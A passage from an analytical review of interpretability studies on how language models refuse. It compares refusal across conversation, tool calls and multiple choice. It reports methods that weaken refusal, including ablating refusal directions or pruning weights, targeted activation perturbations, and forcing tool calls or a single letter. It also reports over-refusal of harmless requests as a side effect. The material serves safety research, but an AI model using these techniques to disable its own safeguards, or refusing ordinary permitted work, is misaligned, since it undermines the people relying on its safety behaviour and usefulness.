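In the intact model, v′ is 7. Ablating the first direction before that layer sets u to 0 and reduces v′ to 1. Ablating the second direction instead would leave u at 3, because u does not depend on the second direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it only if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected in later layers as well. They found several refusal directions that met this standard and concluded that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

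This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because two directions can be independent and still contribute to the same decision. Suppose two directions each contribute 2 toward refusal, and neither affects the other. The table compares two hypothetical rules a model might follow.

| Rule | Intact | First direction ablated | Second direction ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the pushes add up to more than 3 | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Complies |
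| Refuse if either push is more than 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

Only the rule in the bottom row describes two mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone. Under that rule, ablating one direction would leave refusal unchanged, so the search by Wollschläger and colleagues would have excluded both. The directions they found behave more like the pushes in the top row, where refusal needs both. They also did not examine whether requests in different formats rely on different directions.

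The bottom row shows why ablating one component at a time can miss a backup mechanism. To test for a backup, an experimenter has to ablate the candidate components together as well as separately.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds involved harmful or inappropriate content. Others involved requests that leave out necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person.

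In Gemma, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing information or ability.

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for prompts it should refuse and 93% for harmless ones. The other two models gave similar results, with some exceptions. Steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests, for instance, left both rates near 50%. The directions differed most in how they made the model refuse. Some produced warnings about harm, while others produced short expressions of confusion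 or reminders that the model isn't human.

These rates are close to 100%, so the directions have little room to differ. Weaker steering showed much the same trade-off between the two groups, although refusals rose slightly more slowly for some of the kinds unrelated to safety.

The ablation results were less uniform. In a pooled test, removing the direction for one kind of refusal stopped 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87% respectively.

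Simple geometry may explain why directions that seem interchangeable under steering are not interchangeable under ablation. Let r be the direction that actually drives refusal, d another direction, and c the cosine similarity between them. Adding an amount α of d raises the push along r by

αc

If the existing push lies entirely along r, ablating d removes only this share of it:

c²

When c is 0.5, steering along d has half the effect of steering along r, and stronger steering can make up the difference. Ablating d removes only a quarter of the component along r, and the ablation can't be strengthened because it already removes d completely. Eleven directions that each partly overlap with one shared direction would produce roughly this pattern.

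Joad and colleagues reached a similar view using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that was active across the different kinds of refusal, and other features that were specific to one style or subject. This fits a shared refusal mechanism with several inputs better than it fits 11 separate mechanisms.

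The evidence is less clear on how far safety refusals can be separated from other refusals. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that lacked information or exceeded its abilities. But in the pooled test, ablating the main safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals on prompts that should be refused. These results are hard to reconcile, so the size of the difference between safety refusals and other refusals is uncertain.

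### A near double dissociation in Gemma

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports the experiment that comes closest to a double dissociation of refusal by lesion. Khindkar and Povarova compared two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses: harmful requests and requests to reveal things about itself, such as its hidden instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features in one layer most associated with each kind, then switched off one set at a time. They scored the replies with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases.

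| | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features ablated | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features ablated | 95% | 35% | 0% |

By these figures, each ablation greatly reduced one kind of refusal and left the other almost intact. Each damaged copy also refused one kind of request more often than the other copy did, so the simplest resource artifact can't explain the result. Switching off random features had no effect. As Khindkar and Povarova ablated more features, the targeted refusals fell further and the others stayed near their original level, as expected if the damage were selective.

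The result became much weaker when a language model judged what the replies actually did.

| | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, intact model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, harm features ablated | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Questions about the model, intact model | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Questions about the model, self-reference features ablated | 40% | 50% | 10% |

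After the self-reference ablation, the model still declined or deflected 18 of the 20 questions about itself, though it had mostly stopped using the phrases that the program looked for. The judge's rating of its compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the plausible range included no change (−0.15 to 0.55). The harm ablation raised the compliance rating on the 20 harmful requests by 0.85, with a range of 0.30 to 1.50. These results give good evidence for the harm half of the double dissociation and little for the self-reference half.

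Another test supports the idea that these parts of the model affect how it refuses. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about itself, the model still refused at least 80% of the time, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16.

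Khindkar and Povarova also tested whether Gemma has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one refusal stage. They repeated the ablations in an earlier layer and a later one. In the earlier layer, the self-reference ablation had some effect, while the harm ablation had almost none. In the later layer, the harm ablation also made Gemma more compliant with questions about itself, by 0.65 points on the judge's scale.

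Khindkar and Povarova prefer the two-circuit explanation because the effects appear at different depths. But two detectors could also operate at different depths and feed a common stage, which would explain why damage in a late layer spreads to both kinds of request. Khindkar and Povarova attribute the spread to the late layer's role in choosing the words of a refusal, which may be right. The experiment can't settle the question with so few requests and only three layers. It also compared two subjects rather than two formats, which Rodríguez and colleagues compared by ablating neurons.

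### Refusing for safety and for lack of knowledge

A model may decline a question because answering would be harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. The replies can look alike, so comparing the two kinds of refusal is a good way to test whether similar behavior has a common source. Two studies that compared them reached apparently opposite conclusions.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something that doesn't exist or that the model couldn't know, and another asked about a real but sensitive target. Each of these two was paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

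They subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its partner, which gave one direction for safety refusals and one for knowledge refusals. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models. Son and colleagues also found that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them, and took this as a sign that the common part dominates. But that figure follows from the similarity c itself:

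√((1 + c) / 2)

Even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71 on the line between them, so the result adds no evidence beyond the similarity.

Probes showed that the overlap was lopsided. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. A signal specific to knowledge refusals appeared sharply in the last few layers. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing through a shared process and then specifies the reason.

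Their interventions give this some support. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more answerable prompts, with a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma. Ablating ten selected attention heads weakened the signal specific to knowledge refusals more than ablating random heads did. However, the ablation test measured this internal signal, not whether the model still refused.

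In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found almost no overlap between the safety and knowledge directions. Their cosine similarity in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183 in any layer. It was also close to zero in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the layers tested. Different prompts probably account for much of the disagreement with Son and colleagues. Son and colleagues closely matched the topic and wording of the two kinds of refusal, and kept only prompt sets in which all six models refused both.

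Aaliyan also measured how ablation changed the model's behavior. In the strongest setting, removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%. The model still declined 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 82% before, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two kinds of refusal shared a final stage that relied on this direction, both should have fallen.

The reverse test was inconclusive. Ablating the knowledge direction only weakly affected even knowledge refusals, so the test could not show whether safety refusals would survive without the mechanism behind knowledge refusals. The experiments therefore show only a single dissociation. A probe identified the knowledge prompts perfectly at the selected layer, so the information was present, but the model may encode it in several directions or may not use this one to decide whether to refuse.

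The formula above predicts a different result here than for the 11 kinds of refusal. Ablating a direction with a similarity of 0.049 to another should remove about 0.2% of a push along the other, compared with 49% to 63% for the similarities that Son and colleagues found. Repeating Aaliyan's ablations on Son and colleagues' matched prompts would show whether the apparent independence depends on how the experimenter chose the prompts.

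### Refusing harm and producing it

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare their method to lesion studies. They pruned individual weights (set them to zero) instead of ablating a direction. They looked for the weights that most supported harmful answers and those that most supported refusal, excluding weights important for ordinary tasks. The weights for harmful answers made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total.

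| Model | Weights removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those for harmful answers | 99% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those for refusal | 6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Those for harmful answers | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Those for refusal | 4% | 0.78 |

When a model still tended to refuse, the researchers bypassed refusal and measured how harmful its answers were. Orgad and colleagues call the pattern a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful content.

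A model that refuses more will seem worse at producing harm even if it has lost no ability to do so. To check for this, the researchers also disabled refusal before testing the pruned models. Llama's harmfulness score on new harmful requests still fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so something other than extra refusals must account for part of the loss.

However, only one side of this dissociation is a safety mechanism; the other is the ability that safety training is meant to restrain. The result resembles the competition arrangement, in which different components promote answering and refusing, and it leaves open whether refusal itself has one mechanism or several.

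Orgad and colleagues looked for the smallest run of consecutive layers in which pruning would remove as much refusal as pruning the whole model. In Llama and two sizes of Qwen, 11% to 16% of the layers was enough. For harmful answers, the run had to cover at least half the layers in Llama and more than half in both Qwen models. Refusal seems to pass through a fairly narrow bottleneck. The experiment did not compare request formats, so requests in different formats could still reach that bottleneck by different paths.

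The sets of weights behind four abilities (producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting harm) hardly overlapped. Any two sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Pruning one set could still affect another ability. Removing the weights for refusal lowered Qwen's rate of recognizing harmful requests from 99% to 63%, and a much larger lesion lowered it to 18%. After the larger lesion, Qwen wrote fluent but absurd explanations, for instance that a request was harmful because of its spelling mistakes.

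Removing the weights for harmful answers also had side effects that standard tests of ability would have missed. Llama performed nearly as well as before on most tests, but its refusals of harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The two Qwen models usually still answered such questions, but often apologized first. Orgad and colleagues think some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

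Their random control removed the same number of weights, of similar size, from each part of the network and had almost no effect. This rules out the number of missing weights as the explanation. It is less useful for ruling out general disruption, because most single weights in a large model matter little, so a random lesion does much less overall damage than a targeted one.

Two other comparisons are stricter. Pruning the next most important weights for harmful answers reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top ones. When the researchers pruned weights for factual knowledge, the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. The method therefore doesn't separate every ability it is applied to, which makes the separation of harmful answers more credible. An equally strict control for refusal would be a lesion that harms the model's general abilities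 as much as the refusal lesion does but leaves refusal intact.

### The same refusals with different margins

Two models can refuse equally often, yet one can be easier to push into complying. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* with altered versions of three small models. The altered versions refused ordinary harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a probe trained on the original models scored almost perfectly on both. But a small, targeted disturbance of the activations made the altered versions comply with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random disturbances of the same size never produced more than 12% compliance.

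Jiang and colleagues built these models to prove that such a difference is possible, and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. A model that refuses equally often in two formats could also have a smaller margin in one, for example because its refusal training included fewer examples in that format. A moderate ablation would then look like damage to a separate mechanism. Experimenters can guard against this by plotting refusals in both formats as they increase the ablation. If the two curves have the same shape but one begins to fall sooner, a difference in margin is the simpler explanation.

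## Tool calls: refusal compared in behavior and inside the model

Rodríguez and colleagues have made the fullest comparison of refusal in conversation and in tool calls, measuring both the models' behavior and the activations behind it. They used harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test set that pairs each request with the software functions needed to carry it out.

They moved from conversation to tool calls in steps. They first tested plain conversation, then told the model it was an agent with tools but listed none. Next, they listed the relevant functions and seven general ones, but still asked for an answer in prose. They ran this condition with and without a general instruction to prefer tools. Finally, they told the model to carry out the request with the tools. They averaged each result over three wordings of the closing instruction.

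| Model | Conversation | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible and encouraged | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
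| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusals fell in every model between the first condition and the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent role alone had little consistent effect. Much of the fall came as soon as the tools were visible, even though the closing instruction still asked for prose. Visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's total fall, or 35% to 88% when the model was also encouraged to use them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that also process images.

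The scoring method changed at the same step as the refusal rates, from a language-model judge to a program that looked for harmful calls. The program counts a reply with a harmful call as compliance even if the reply also contains a written refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found written refusals alongside 33.6% of harmful calls across seven models, but only 11.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. If that lower share applied here, scoring would explain about 10 points of Llama's 84-point gap. It could explain a much larger share of a narrow gap such as Gemma-4-12B's. The program may also undercount compliance, because it can miss harmful text written without a tool call.

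Testing only one reply probably exaggerates Llama's gap too. When Rodríguez and colleagues used a larger pool of requests and let the models work over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate in tool calls rose from 7.5% to 31.6%. The other models' rates changed by about 7 percentage points or less.

The gap also appeared in 250 scenarios where a user asked the model to disclose someone's private information against its instructions. Refusals fell by 4 to 99 points in all eight models, although the smallest drop, in gpt-oss-20b, could be due to chance.

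### The monotonic-curve test on real models

No model refused more often in tool calls than in conversation, but the models rank differently in the two formats. Qwen3-8B refused more often than Gemma-4-12B in conversation (97.1% against 93.5%) but less often in tool calls (53.7% against 78.0%). Because gpt-oss-20b refused more often than either of them in both formats, no consistently rising or consistently falling curve relating the two refusal rates can pass through all three models. This is a reversed association, the pattern that state-trace analysis tests for. Eleven of the 28 pairs of models change order between the formats.

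The reversal between Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B is fragile, because it depends on a difference of 3.6 points between two rates close to 100%. A ceiling reduces the measured gap between two models without changing their true order, so chance or scoring errors can determine which one ranks first. For Gemma-4-12B alone, the difference between the two conditions without tools had a plausible range of −3.7 to +4.6 points. Scoring is also less certain for Qwen3-8B. On a sample of 40 of its conversational replies, a second judge agreed with the first 72.5% of the time, compared with 95% for Gemma-4-12B.

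The reversal is much clearer between Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. In conversation, Llama refused 94.1% of requests and Ministral 72.5%, but in tool calls Llama refused 9.6% and Ministral 45.4%. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Gemma-4-12B refused more often than Ministral in both formats, so the curve breaks here as well. Llama and Ministral also switched order in the privacy scenarios.

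Even this reversal depends on what counts as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B declined without giving a reason in 65% of its conversational replies to harmful requests. If only refusals that mention harm count, its refusal rate drops to 29.0%, below Ministral's 69.5%, and the two models no longer change order. This definition is probably too strict, because Llama-3.1-8B declined without a reason only 21% of the time when the request was harmless. The stricter definition also produces new reversals, such as one between Ministral and Llama-3.1-70B. Some models therefore seem to break the curve under either definition, but which ones do so depends on the definition.

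These eight models came from five families with different training, so they may not share a safety system. A tool-call threshold that varies between them would be enough to move points off the curve. The test would be more informative within a single model. Psychologists sometimes apply it to one person at a time, as in *Opportunity for verbalization does not improve visual change detection performance*, a study of visual memory. The equivalent for refusal would be to compare copies of one model that received different amounts of safety training.

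### Harm remains readable in tool calls

The internal measurements compare formats within each model, so they avoid the problem of different safety systems. Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from conversations and another from tool calls, using activations just before the first word of the reply. They tested each direction on requests they had not used to compute it.

Each direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other format. The conversational direction scored 0.76 to 0.91 on tool calls, and the tool-call direction scored 0.73 to 0.94 on conversation (0.5 is chance). For tool calls, using both directions together changed the score by at most 0.02 compared with the better one alone. Two detectors that responded to different properties of a request should have done better in combination, so two such detectors are unlikely, though two that duplicate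 each other remain possible.

The two directions were not the same, though. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same format had similarities of at least 0.94. To see how poorly aligned directions can both detect harm, let D be the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless tool-call requests. The separation between those averages along the conversational direction r is

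D · r = ‖D‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, cos θ is 0.22, so the conversational direction picks up 22% of the separation that the tool-call direction does. It can still rank a harmful request above a harmless one 81% of the time if the requests within each group also differ little along it.

Models with poorly aligned directions did not reliably have wide format gaps. Gemma-4-12B had the narrowest gap despite a similarity of only 0.25, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points even though its similarity was 0.61. In the privacy scenarios, however, the two Gemma models had the best-aligned directions and small gaps.

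In most models, the directions moved further apart in later layers. Those layers also prepare the first token of the reply, which depends on whether the reply is a sentence or a tool call. Part of the divergence may therefore reflect the type of reply being prepared rather than how the model detects harm.

### A higher refusal threshold

If harm is still readable, the difference may be how high the harm reading must be before the model refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusals at equal harm readings and found a higher threshold in tool calls than in conversation in all eight models. In five of them, the conversational threshold was below the reading for every harmful request, so its exact value is unknown. A threshold that low should also make models refuse many harmless requests. By the same definition of refusal, the models declined 23% to 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests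 in conversation.

The gap was widest for the third of requests with the weakest harm readings, at 43 to 98 points, and narrower for the third with the strongest. Plotted against the harm reading, refusal rose abruptly in tool calls but was fairly flat in conversation. The different shapes might suggest two decision rules, but a single rule with a shifted threshold can produce both. Suppose the refusal rate is σ(4(h − t)), where h is the harm signal, σ is the logistic function and the threshold t is 0 in conversation and 2 in tool calls:

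| Harm signal | Refusals in conversation | Refusals in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

In these invented figures, the gap shrinks from 96 points to 2 as the requests become more blatant. The conversational curve looks flat only because every request is well above its threshold.

These readings may measure more than harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt, where Rodríguez and colleagues took their readings, reflect the coming reply more than the harmfulness of the request. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned where they could estimate both. But the readings can't simply reflect the decision to refuse, because refusal rates differed between the two formats even when the readings were equal.

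The harm signal was also lower in tool calls for 81% to 100% of requests in the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b. Rodríguez and colleagues compared this shift with shifts along 400 random directions and found it unremarkable, between the 26th and 60th percentiles. Switching format moves the activations in many directions at once, and the comparison gives no sign of a process that specifically suppresses the harm signal. Whatever the cause, a later layer that reads the harm direction would still receive a weaker signal.

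Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weaker signal causes unsafe calls. They derived a direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and the signal along it fell in four of five models when tools were available. They then copied the signal's value from the conversational version of each request into the tool-call version. This reversed 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma-3-27B but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most reversals, the model made no call at all rather than a safe one.

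A weakened signal therefore explains some of the failures, probably a minority in most of these models. The true share could be larger, because Gupta and colleagues restored the signal along only one direction, and did so more than four-fifths of the way through the network, where much of the decision may already be fixed.

### The neurons behind the harm signal

Rodríguez and colleagues also asked whether the same neurons produce the harm signal in both formats. They examined four consecutive late layers and computed a harm direction r for each layer from both formats together. A neuron with activity a and output vector o contributes to the signal

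s = a(o · r)

The difference between a neuron's average contribution for harmful requests and for harmless ones, Δs, measures how much it helps to separate them. The researchers calculated Δs in each format and ranked the neurons by

q = |Δs in tool calls| − |Δs in conversation|

The researchers put the neurons with the highest values of q in the tool-call set and those with the lowest in the conversational set. To ablate a set, they replaced each neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests in the same format. They then measured how much the harm signal fell in the last layer, using requests that they had not used to choose the neurons.

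Seven of the eight models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of their neurons. In all seven, with sets of 800 neurons or more, ablating a format's own set reduced that format's harm signal more than ablating either the other format's set or random neurons from the same layers with similar overall contributions. With sets of 8,000 neurons, this pattern held in both formats at once for 89% of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-70B but only 50% in Qwen3-8B. It did not hold reliably in the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its neurons.

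The selection method makes much of this apparent double dissociation unsurprising. Setting a neuron to its harmless average lowers the mean signal for harmful requests in that layer by exactly Δs, the quantity the researchers used to choose the neurons. The result was still not guaranteed, because the ranking ignores whether a neuron raises or lowers the signal, and later layers could have compensated for the loss. It shows that the differences hold for new requests and persist to the end of the network.

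The researchers expressed the effects relative to how much they varied between requests. The effects are therefore a guide to consistency, and do not show how much of the signal each set supplies. Two sets that both serve both formats, in different proportions, could produce the same pattern, as these invented figures show:

| | Harm signal in conversation | Harm signal in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
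| Intact model | 8 | 7 |
| Conversational set ablated | 2 | 4 |
| Tool-call set ablated | 6 | 3 |

Each format loses more of its signal when its own set of neurons is missing, yet neither set serves only one format. Chater's blister example has the same pattern. Suppose the model refuses in either format when the signal is above 5. Ablating the conversational set would then stop refusals in both formats, while ablating the tool-call set would stop them only in tool calls. A double dissociation in the harm signal would therefore produce only a single dissociation in refusal. The neuron experiment measured the signal, not refusals, so it doesn't show which of these patterns real refusals would follow.

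*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) raises a related problem for brain scans. If one region is most active when a process is in low demand and another when it is in high demand, each can respond more to a different task, even though the tasks differ only in how much they demand of that process. A change of format might likewise alter a single quantity, such as how ready the model is to act, with different neurons most active at different levels of it. Measuring both sets of neurons in the intermediate conditions, where tools are visible but the model is asked for prose, could help test this.

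Attention heads did not show the same separation. Rodríguez and colleagues ran 28 tests, covering two formats and two head counts in each dense model. In eight, ablating the other format's heads reduced the harm signal more than ablating the format's own. In six, ablating random heads had a larger effect than ablating the selected ones. The remaining heads may have compensated for the missing ones, so this is weak evidence that the formats share their heads. But it leaves evidence for separate components only in the neuron layers.

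### Shifted threshold or partly separate machinery

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tool use changes how a model converts its harm signal into refusal, and that the formats rely on partly distinct neurons. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the first is more relevant to the gap in refusal between formats. The neuron experiment concerns how the model builds its harm signal, and the gap remains even when the harm readings are equal, so the distinct neurons could contribute little to it.

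Other experiments show that a model's refusal threshold can move while its sensitivity, or ability to tell requests apart, stays much the same. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the instructions given to 13 models before each request. Every model had a lower refusal threshold with instructions that emphasized refusing than with instructions that emphasized answering. Effects on sensitivity were smaller and less consistent. They did not test agents, but tool instructions could have a similar effect.

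A model's readiness to use tools can also be adjusted. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on ordinary tool-use questions and raised its rate of calling tools from 37% to 55%. When they trained each of four models to imitate a steered copy of itself, the threshold for acting shifted, but sensitivity did not change significantly.

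Competition from the tendency to make a call could move the threshold for refusal in tool calls. Models refuse less once tools are visible, which fits this explanation because the model then has a function that would carry out the request. Steering experiments by Gupta and colleagues also suggest that refusing and calling trade off. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. However, a direction that discourages all calls would have the same effect, so the result doesn't establish competition. Refusal in tool calls was also generally easier to disrupt than refusal in conversation, which would be expected if it had a smaller margin above its threshold.

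The most direct evidence that refusals in prose and in tool calls share some mechanisms comes from a training experiment. Nawal and colleagues trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with answers, with no tool calls in the data. They then tested whether the models would use a web-retrieval tool for other harmful requests. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still made at least 95% of harmless calls, rounded to the nearest point. If the mechanisms were entirely independent, training on written refusals would not have reduced harmful tool calls.

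The carryover was incomplete, since Llama still made about half of the harmful calls. Either a shared mechanism with a higher threshold in tool calls or two overlapping mechanisms could explain this. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once. The other four models either lost much of their harmless tool use or produced malformed calls, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. Steering along the direction for written refusal reduced harmful calls in three models, by as much as 71 points, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

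No experiment here distinguishes a shifted threshold from separate routes after detection, because none ablated each format's neurons and counted refusals in both formats. Gemma-4-12B would suit that test because it often refuses in both. Rodríguez and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where possible, so the test would also need to be repeated with reasoning on.

The cause of the gap is also unresolved. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that training models to carry out agent tasks made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. Such training might also create the gap. If so, refusals should fall mainly in tool calls, which a developer could test by measuring refusal in both formats before and after the training.

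## Multiple choice and structured text compared in behavior and inside the model

Researchers can test the competition explanation more closely with multiple choice than with tool calls, because the required output is a single letter and they can locate the attention heads that promote it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

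### Hazardous questions with and without options

Epifantsev and colleagues used WMDP, a public set of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These are ordinary exam questions with one correct answer, unlike Chen and colleagues' questions, where every option was harmful. For the open-ended version, Epifantsev's group removed the options and reworded 23% of the questions so they made sense without them.

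They sampled eight or ten replies to each open-ended question and searched them for refusal phrases. In multiple choice, they looked only at the most probable next token and counted a refusal if it wasn't one of the four answer letters. Refusals were close to zero in multiple choice, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended replies.

The gap is modest when averaged over all the questions, because Llama refused in only 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%. The internal comparisons therefore focus on questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten replies, and on the 67 that Qwen refused at least once. Llama chose the correct letter about as often for the questions it often refused as for the ones it never refused, so its open-ended refusals don't come from ignorance.

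Part of the gap may be reasonable because the two kinds of answer differ in content. A letter only points to one of four answers the user already has, while an open-ended reply has to supply the answer and may explain it.

### The tuned lens

Epifantsev and colleagues estimated the next token at every layer to see when the letter and the refusal emerged. An older technique, the logit lens, takes the model's final conversion of the residual stream into probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable. In BLOOM and OPT, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had most recently read. One reason is that different layers can represent the same feature in different ways, so the final conversion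 doesn't decode earlier layers correctly.

The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Here h is the residual stream after layer ℓ, W and norm are the model's final conversion and rescaling, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The experimenter fits the matrix A and the vector b so that p comes as close as possible to the probabilities the model produces after its last layer. Because the target is the model's output rather than the right answer, picking up information that the model doesn't use would do little to improve the fit. Belrose and colleagues also ablated the directions that most influenced the lens and found that these directions tended to strongly influence the model's output too.

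### When the letter and the refusal appear

Epifantsev and colleagues measured refusal by the probability that a reply would open with a word typical of refusals. For Llama, this word was "I", which opened 99.5% of its open-ended refusals and only 1.7% of its other open-ended replies.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes probable (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
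| Refusal measure builds up (open-ended) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In the open-ended version, the refusal measure rose gradually and climbed higher for questions the model often refused. In multiple choice, it stayed near zero in every layer, and the correct letter appeared just as abruptly for those questions as for the rest.

The flat refusal curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted a separate lens to each format and the multiple-choice lens learned from outputs that were nearly always letters. That lens may not show a refusal even if one is forming. The jump in the correct letter is more convincing, because a general bias toward letters would not favor the correct one.

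Other research suggests that the model may select an option before these layers attach a letter to it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the letter depended mainly on attention in a few middle layers, and later layers made it more probable. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, a probe applied immediately after the last option could already identify which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters, probes at this point still identified the option but not its new letter, while probes just before the answer identified the new letter but not the option. Competition with refusal could therefore begin before the end of the prompt, where Epifantsev and colleagues applied their lens.

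### A weaker signal before the letter

Epifantsev and colleagues also compared the models' activations with the refusal direction, which they computed from a different set of prompts. These are the cosine similarities in layer 11 of Llama:

| | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | About 0.34 |
| Often-refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
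| Harmless reference prompts | About 0.03 |

Alignment with the refusal direction was about a third as strong in multiple choice as in the open-ended version. In the open-ended version, it was higher for questions Llama refused more often, but this difference disappeared in multiple choice. Qwen showed the same trend, but all its values were near zero.

The letter-promoting heads that the researchers later ablated can't have caused this drop, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and a later layer cannot change an earlier one while the model is processing the same prompt. Something must already have weakened the alignment by layer 11. The demand for a letter may be the cause, but the two formats also differed in their system prompts and amount of text.

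The drop may also overstate how much of the refusal signal was missing. Cosine similarity divides the activation's component along the refusal direction by the activation's total length:

cos θ = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

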